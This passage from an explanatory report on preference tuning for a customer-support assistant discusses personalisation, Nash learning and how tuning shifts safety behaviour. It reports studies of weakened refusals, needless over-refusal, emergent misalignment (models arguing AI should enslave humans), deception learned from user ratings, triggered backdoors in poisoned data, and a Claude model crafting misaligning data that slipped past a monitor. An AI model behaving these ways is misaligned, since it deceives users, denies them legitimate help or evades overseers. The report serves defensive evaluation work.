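People preferred both tuned models to the prompted one, even though the prompted one used 38 times as many tokens. But the personalised model was only marginally better than the one trained on pooled preferences. This is the best evidence that pooling does less harm in practice than one might expect from the theory, perhaps because people want many of the same things from an assistant. Participants had given about 45 ratings each, so a lack of data doesn't obviously explain the small gain, but their tastes may have changed in two years.

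*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) reports a larger benefit from 15 comparisons per person. Its 28 volunteers preferred answers adjusted to their own tastes over GPT-4o's original answers 67% of the time (95% confidence interval: 57% to 77%). However, the study didn't compare the adjusted answers with those of a model tuned on pooled preferences, so its result doesn't contradict PRISM-X.

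A company can also combine prompting with training, which PRISM-X didn't test. Each training record can include a system message such as "This customer prefers short answers" or "This customer prefers detail", which OpenAI's file format allows. The context is then no longer hidden, and opposite labels don't conflict because they belong to different prompts.

Nash learning looks for a mix of answers that no other mix beats more than half the time, and it doesn't need scores to do so. For the cycle of A, B and C, that mix gives each answer a third of the time. Nash learning can use preference models like those in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026), which can represent cycles because they compare two answers directly.

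*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) proves that Nash learning has the best possible worst-case guarantee on average value. If raters choose an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 about 98% of the time, Nash learning achieves at least 48% of the best average value, given enough data. When raters choose very decisively, DPO's worst case is at least about twice as bad, and it can be far worse when training also limits drift. But Nash learning doesn't protect minorities. In the 60/40 example, with no limit on drift, it gives everyone A, because A beats any mix that includes B.

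Protecting the worst-off group is difficult because comparisons don't show which group that is. Suppose group 1 values A at 2 and B at 1, while group 2 values A at 0 and B at 3. The lowest value is 0 for A and 1 for B, so B seems fairer. If we add 5 to both of group 2's values, its choices stay the same, but the lowest value is now 2 for A and 1 for B, so A seems fairer.

Some methods instead minimise the largest training loss of any group. But a group whose members are split 60/40 can't have a loss below 0.673, so such a method might keep favouring a group just because its choices are hard to predict.

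Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, compare each group's outcome with the best that a fixed mix of answers could do for that group. Their method gives users different mixes depending on their groups, which can overlap. They tested it by simulating one comparison per person from 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. Under Nash learning with one mix for everyone, the worst-served group's own best mix would have been worth 1.28 times as much to it as the mix it got. The new method reduced this ratio to 1.08. Serving all four coffees equally often, with no learning, gave 1.12, so learning from pooled preferences had made some groups worse off. The experiment didn't train a language model, so it is unclear how well the method would work for one.

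### Is averaging a fault?

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that a single reward signal loses real differences between users, such as whether they want a formal or casual style. It recommends using prompts for a user's immediate context and training for long-term preferences. The argument is strong for a public assistant, since someone who likes formal answers should not get casual ones just because most people prefer them.

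A company with a house style, by contrast, doesn't need to preserve its raters' differing tastes in the model. If 40 of Good Vibes Corp's 100 raters choose the curt answer, they may have misunderstood what the company wants. The company should make its standard clearer and have the pairs labelled again.

Even a public assistant should sometimes give everyone the same answer. Shirali and colleagues point out that a single model may be better where a broadly accepted view of truth or safety matters more than individual preferences. Giving more weight to people with stronger preferences would have helped the low-income students, but Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

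Many companies will want to standardise some qualities and personalise others. Good Vibes Corp's warranty is the same for every customer, and the company may want every reply to be warm. But it has little reason to send long replies to customers who like short ones. In its training pairs, it could always prefer warm answers, and prefer longer or shorter ones depending on the system message.

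## What happens to the model's safety behaviour?

Tuning a model for tone can change which requests it refuses, even if nothing in the training file concerns safety. Most of the evidence comes from SFT, although DPO can have the same effect. Preference pairs can also make a model safer, but they often increase refusals of harmless requests too.

### Why tone and refusals are connected

A model's warmth and its refusals come from the same weights, so training on a question about a late parcel can also change the reply to a dangerous request. The first few words of a reply often determine whether the model refuses. Suppose a model opens with a refusal for 98% of harmful requests and with something like "Happy to help!" for the other 2%. If training on cheerful support answers multiplied the odds of the cheerful opening by 20 on every prompt, the refusal rate would fall to 71%. The real effect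 would probably be smaller, because harmful requests are so different from support questions.

Good Vibes Corp's 400 pairs contain no harmful requests, so neither the training loss nor the validation loss would show a change in how the model responds to such requests. β offers little protection, because DPO measures drift from the reference model only on the answers in those pairs.

### Weaker refusals from harmless data

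*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reported that SFT on Alpaca and Dolly, two ordinary instruction datasets, could weaken a model's safeguards even when the user had no bad intentions. According to *Safety Offset Learning* (2026), later work found that the effect depends on which harmless examples are used.

*When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) measured the effects of harmless fine-tuning on a Qwen 2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights, which had already been safety-trained with DPO. The model's rate of needless refusals fell from 69% to 32%. That drop is welcome, but it shows how easily later training can change what a model refuses. Accuracy on GSM8K's maths problems also fell, from 62.5% to 36.5%, while accuracy on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, barely changed.

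The most direct evidence on DPO comes from *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2026), which weakened refusals in both proprietary and open models using a very small set of harmless preference pairs chosen for that purpose. Existing data audits struggled to detect the problem. Razin and colleagues used pairs meant to raise refusal rates and found that they lowered them, but those pairs were about unsafe requests. Neither experiment shows how much an ordinary tone-tuning job would change refusals, so the size of the risk for Good Vibes Corp is unknown.

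### Preference pairs that teach safety

A typical safety pair contains a harmful request and two answers, with the safe answer preferred to the unsafe one. In *Suan*, Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026) trained eight open base models with SFT on Alpaca, then on such pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF to compare DPO, IPO and their own loss, Suan. The table shows their published scores, averaged over the eight models.

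| | SFT only | DPO | IPO | Suan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered (HarmBench) | 39.6% | 4.8% | 26.3% | 11.6% |
| Harmless requests refused (OR-Bench) | 1.9% | 31.7% | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| Helpfulness, from 1 to 5 (AlpacaEval) | 4.31 | 3.93 | 4.30 | 4.37 |
| Exam accuracy (MMLU) | 59.0% | 54.6% | 58.3% | 57.7% |

DPO made the models much safer, but they then refused nearly a third of the OR-Bench requests, which sound dangerous but are harmless. One request was for instructions on creating a harmless virtual virus for teaching.

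Cherednichenko and Klypa make three criticisms of standard losses like DPO's:

- Training rarely reaches the loss's theoretical optimum, so the size of each update matters more than the properties of that optimum. DPO's updates take no account of how probable the answers already are.
- DPO's substitute for a KL penalty doesn't hold each answer near its original probability, which allows likelihood displacement.
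- Some of the theory assumes that the reference model wrote the answers in the file, which is usually false. Running SFT on the preferred answers first doesn't make it true.

The first criticism may help to explain the needless refusals. Suppose a refusal has a log-probability of −20 and the harmful answer −30, so the model already strongly favours refusing. At the start of training, DPO gives this pair a weight of 0.5, the same as any other pair, and pushes the model to refuse even more readily. Suan instead bases the weight on the current gap between the answers:

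weight = σ( log π(l) − log π(w) − τ )

At the recommended τ of 1, this pair's weight is about 0.00002, so the pair has almost no effect on training. If the harmful answer were ahead, at −18 against −20, the weight would be 0.73.

Suan also penalises each answer's drift separately. If both answers' log-probabilities fell by 5, DPO's loss wouldn't change, but Suan's would rise by about 0.36 at β = 0.1.

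The comparison somewhat favours Suan, because the researchers chose its τ partly by its score on AlpacaEval, which supplies the helpfulness row, but ran the other methods at their published defaults. The models also had no earlier safety training, unlike the assistants that hosted platforms tune. The platforms described earlier do not offer Suan as a loss.

### Can safety pairs avoid needless refusals?

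Results from other DPO experiments vary. In *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), DPO made an already safe model safer, but its accuracy on a test of needless refusals fell from 91.8% to 80.7%.

*Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) found the opposite with a model for Hausa, a West African language. After SFT, the model refused 40.5% of harmless prompts. DPO lowered this to 11%, while the model still refused every harmful prompt. However, judges rated 94% to 95% of its refusals as low-quality Hausa, because the DPO loss did not specifically reward fluent writing.

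Including harmless prompts in the safety file, with a helpful answer preferred, can probably limit needless refusals. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) used 830 such pairs, among others, and took its answers from the model it was training. Across the reported tests, DPO after SFT lowered the success rate of attacks by 0.5 to 4 points and the rate of needless refusals by 6 to 11 points. Good Vibes Corp could include both a request for help breaking into someone's account, with a refusal preferred, and a request from a customer locked out of their own account, with the usual recovery steps preferred.

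A safety file doesn't have to be large. In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, one kind of attack on the small Qwen model succeeded 24% of the time with 1,000 high-quality pairs and 25% of the time with 5,000 ordinary ones.

Preference pairs can also help restore a model's safety. In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) deliberately made open models unsafe and compared six ways of making them safe again. DPO usually restored the most safety in Llama 3.1, but the model's general ability fell noticeably. Most of the attempts to make Gemma 2 unsafe had failed, and some of the repair methods then made it less safe. A company should therefore test whether its model needs extra safety training before adding any.

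### Emergent misalignment

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, used SFT to train GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user it was insecure. The model then behaved badly on questions unrelated to code. Its responses included arguments that AI should enslave humans, malicious advice and deception. Broadly bad behaviour caused by narrow training is called emergent misalignment.

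A talk about the work, also called *Emergent Misalignment*, describes two controls. Training on secure code caused no misalignment, and training on insecure code caused almost none when the prompts asked for it and gave a reason. So the cause seems to be what the examples imply about the assistant's intentions, rather than the code itself. The misaligned model still refused most harmful requests, so a test of refusals alone could have missed the problem.

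In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) trained models on bad answers in 12 combinations of topic and task, such as financial advice or medical summaries. Misalignment spread more strongly to prompts with the same task than to prompts with the same topic. A model trained to give bad financial advice might therefore be more likely to give bad sports advice than to write bad financial summaries. SFT on good answers from almost any combination brought misalignment close to zero.

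In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo (2026) suggests that models become generally misaligned because this achieves a lower loss than learning to misbehave in only one area. Adding a KL penalty allowed a model to learn the narrow misbehaviour instead, but we can't assume that DPO's β would have the same effect.

Most of this evidence comes from SFT, though *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026) also found the effect with reinforcement learning. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) lists the kinds of training that have produced emergent misalignment, and preference pairs are not among them. Nobody seems to have published a test with DPO yet.

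The closest experiment used KTO, the method that learns from separate ratings. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), Llama 3.1 8B acted as a therapist for simulated users, some of whom held biased views about what they needed. The users rated their conversations, and the researchers trained the model on them. SFT used the 10,000 highest-rated conversations, and KTO also used the 10,000 lowest-rated. The table shows how often the model was deceptive on a separate benchmark, where the untuned model's rate was 26.9%.

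| Share of biased users | After SFT | After KTO |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 27.9% | 27.9% |
| 10% | 30.5% | 31.1% |
| 50% | 33.5% | 31.5% |
| 100% | 36.5% | 32.2% |

Deception rose with both SFT and KTO, but only modestly with KTO. The paper's results for 0% are identical for the two methods in every subcategory, which suggests a shared or copied baseline, so the KTO trend is uncertain. The result still matters to a company that builds pairs from customer ratings, because training will reward false reassurance about refunds if customers rate it highly.

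### How little bad data does it take?

*Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (2024) warned that a small share of corrupted preference data may be enough to change a model. The share can understate the harm, because errors concentrated on one subject do more harm there than ordinary label noise. For example, 100 wrong labels in a file of 10,000 pairs are only 1% of the total, but if those are the only pairs about refunds, every label about refunds is wrong.

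Correct labels don't fully protect against bad data. In *Alignment Tampering* (2026), the bias came from the candidate answers. The biased answers tended to be better in other ways, so people had good reason to prefer them. DPO learned the bias from these preferences, and its implicit reward favoured biased answers in 74.4% of new cases.

Screening the file helps, but harmful data can get through. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked a Claude model to write training data that would misalign a small research model and still pass a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses in production. Claude succeeded when given enough attempts. The test deliberately favoured Claude by letting it practise against the monitor, and Anthropic describes such monitors as one of several defences.

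Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that even training a model on suspect data and testing the result can give false reassurance. In a harmless demonstration, a model trained only on the suspect data never answered in German. A model trained on the same data plus clean data answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt contained a certain name, and never otherwise. In a similar experiment, adding clean data raised the rate of misaligned answers from 6.7% to 15.7%, but only when a certain instruction was present. These experiments used SFT, so we don't know whether preference pairs would have the same effect. The results are still a good reason to test the finished model as well as each part of its training data.

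### What can the checks detect?

| Change | Platform's safety check | Customer's own tests |
|---|---|---|
| More answers to plainly harmful requests | Can block a model that fails too often | Can detect smaller changes from the starting model |
| More needless refusals | Outside OpenAI's 13 categories | Easy to measure |
| More agreement with false claims | Outside the 13 categories | Easy to measure |
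| Broadly bad behaviour | Only where it falls into a category | Partly, by reading answers to open questions |
| Bad behaviour that needs a specific trigger | Unlikely | Unlikely, unless a test happens to include the trigger |

A customer can't tell from a platform's pass mark whether a model's safety has changed. If a platform allowed 5% of answers in a category to fail, a model's failure rate could rise from 0.5% to 4%, eight times as high, and the model would still pass.

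A model can become less safe without scoring lower on ability tests, so these tests can't replace safety tests. When Hu and colleagues mixed 5% bad medical advice into ordinary training data, Qwen 2.5 7B became less honest, but its GSM8K score stayed at 81.5%. Zhang and colleagues found that models they had tried to make unsafe with DPO averaged 75.7 on four ability tests, compared with 74.7 before.

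### A before-and-after test

A company should run the same tests on the starting model and the tuned one, with the same settings and the system message it will use in production.

| Test | Prompts | What to count |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | HarmBench or SORRY-Bench | Harmful requests the model answers |
| Needless refusals | The safe prompts in XSTest, plus support questions such as "How do I kill a frozen app?" | Harmless requests the model refuses |
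| Agreement with false claims | Questions the starting model gets right, followed by a user's objection, plus false claims about company policy | Correct answers the model abandons |
| Unrelated tasks | Samples from MMLU and GSM8K, plus open requests for advice on topics outside the training file | Wrong answers and harmful advice |

The third test matters especially for DPO, because preference training made Olmo 3 give in to users more often. The requests for advice are based on Askin and colleagues' finding about tasks, since a support assistant mostly gives advice.

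Comparing the two models prompt by prompt is best because it can reveal a change that could look like noise in the overall refusal rates. For example, the starting model might refuse 440 of HarmBench's 450 requests and the tuned one 427, a fall of 3 percentage points. If the tuned model newly answered 15 requests and newly refused 2, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance only about 0.2% of the time. Models can answer the same prompt differently each time, so the company should also test the starting model twice to see how many answers change without any training.

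A person should read the answers that an automated judge flags. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* reports that a small Qwen model tuned on harmless data appeared misaligned under the usual test, but the author's own reading of the answers gave that result little support. Tests can also miss real problems. In *Emergent misalignment evident in activations*, better prompts raised a detection score from 8.75 to 24.5, still far below the maximum of 95.

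Some test prompts should closely resemble the training file. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of April 2026*, misalignment that seems to have disappeared on the standard test can return when a prompt resembles the training context. For Good Vibes Corp, this means putting some of the harmful requests and false claims into ordinary-looking messages about gadgets and deliveries.

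If the tuned model answers more harmful requests than it did before tuning, the company can try an earlier checkpoint or a higher β. It can also add safety pairs, including some with harmless requests that the model should answer. It should then repeat all four tests, because a change that restores refusals of harmful requests may also bring back refusals of harmless ones.
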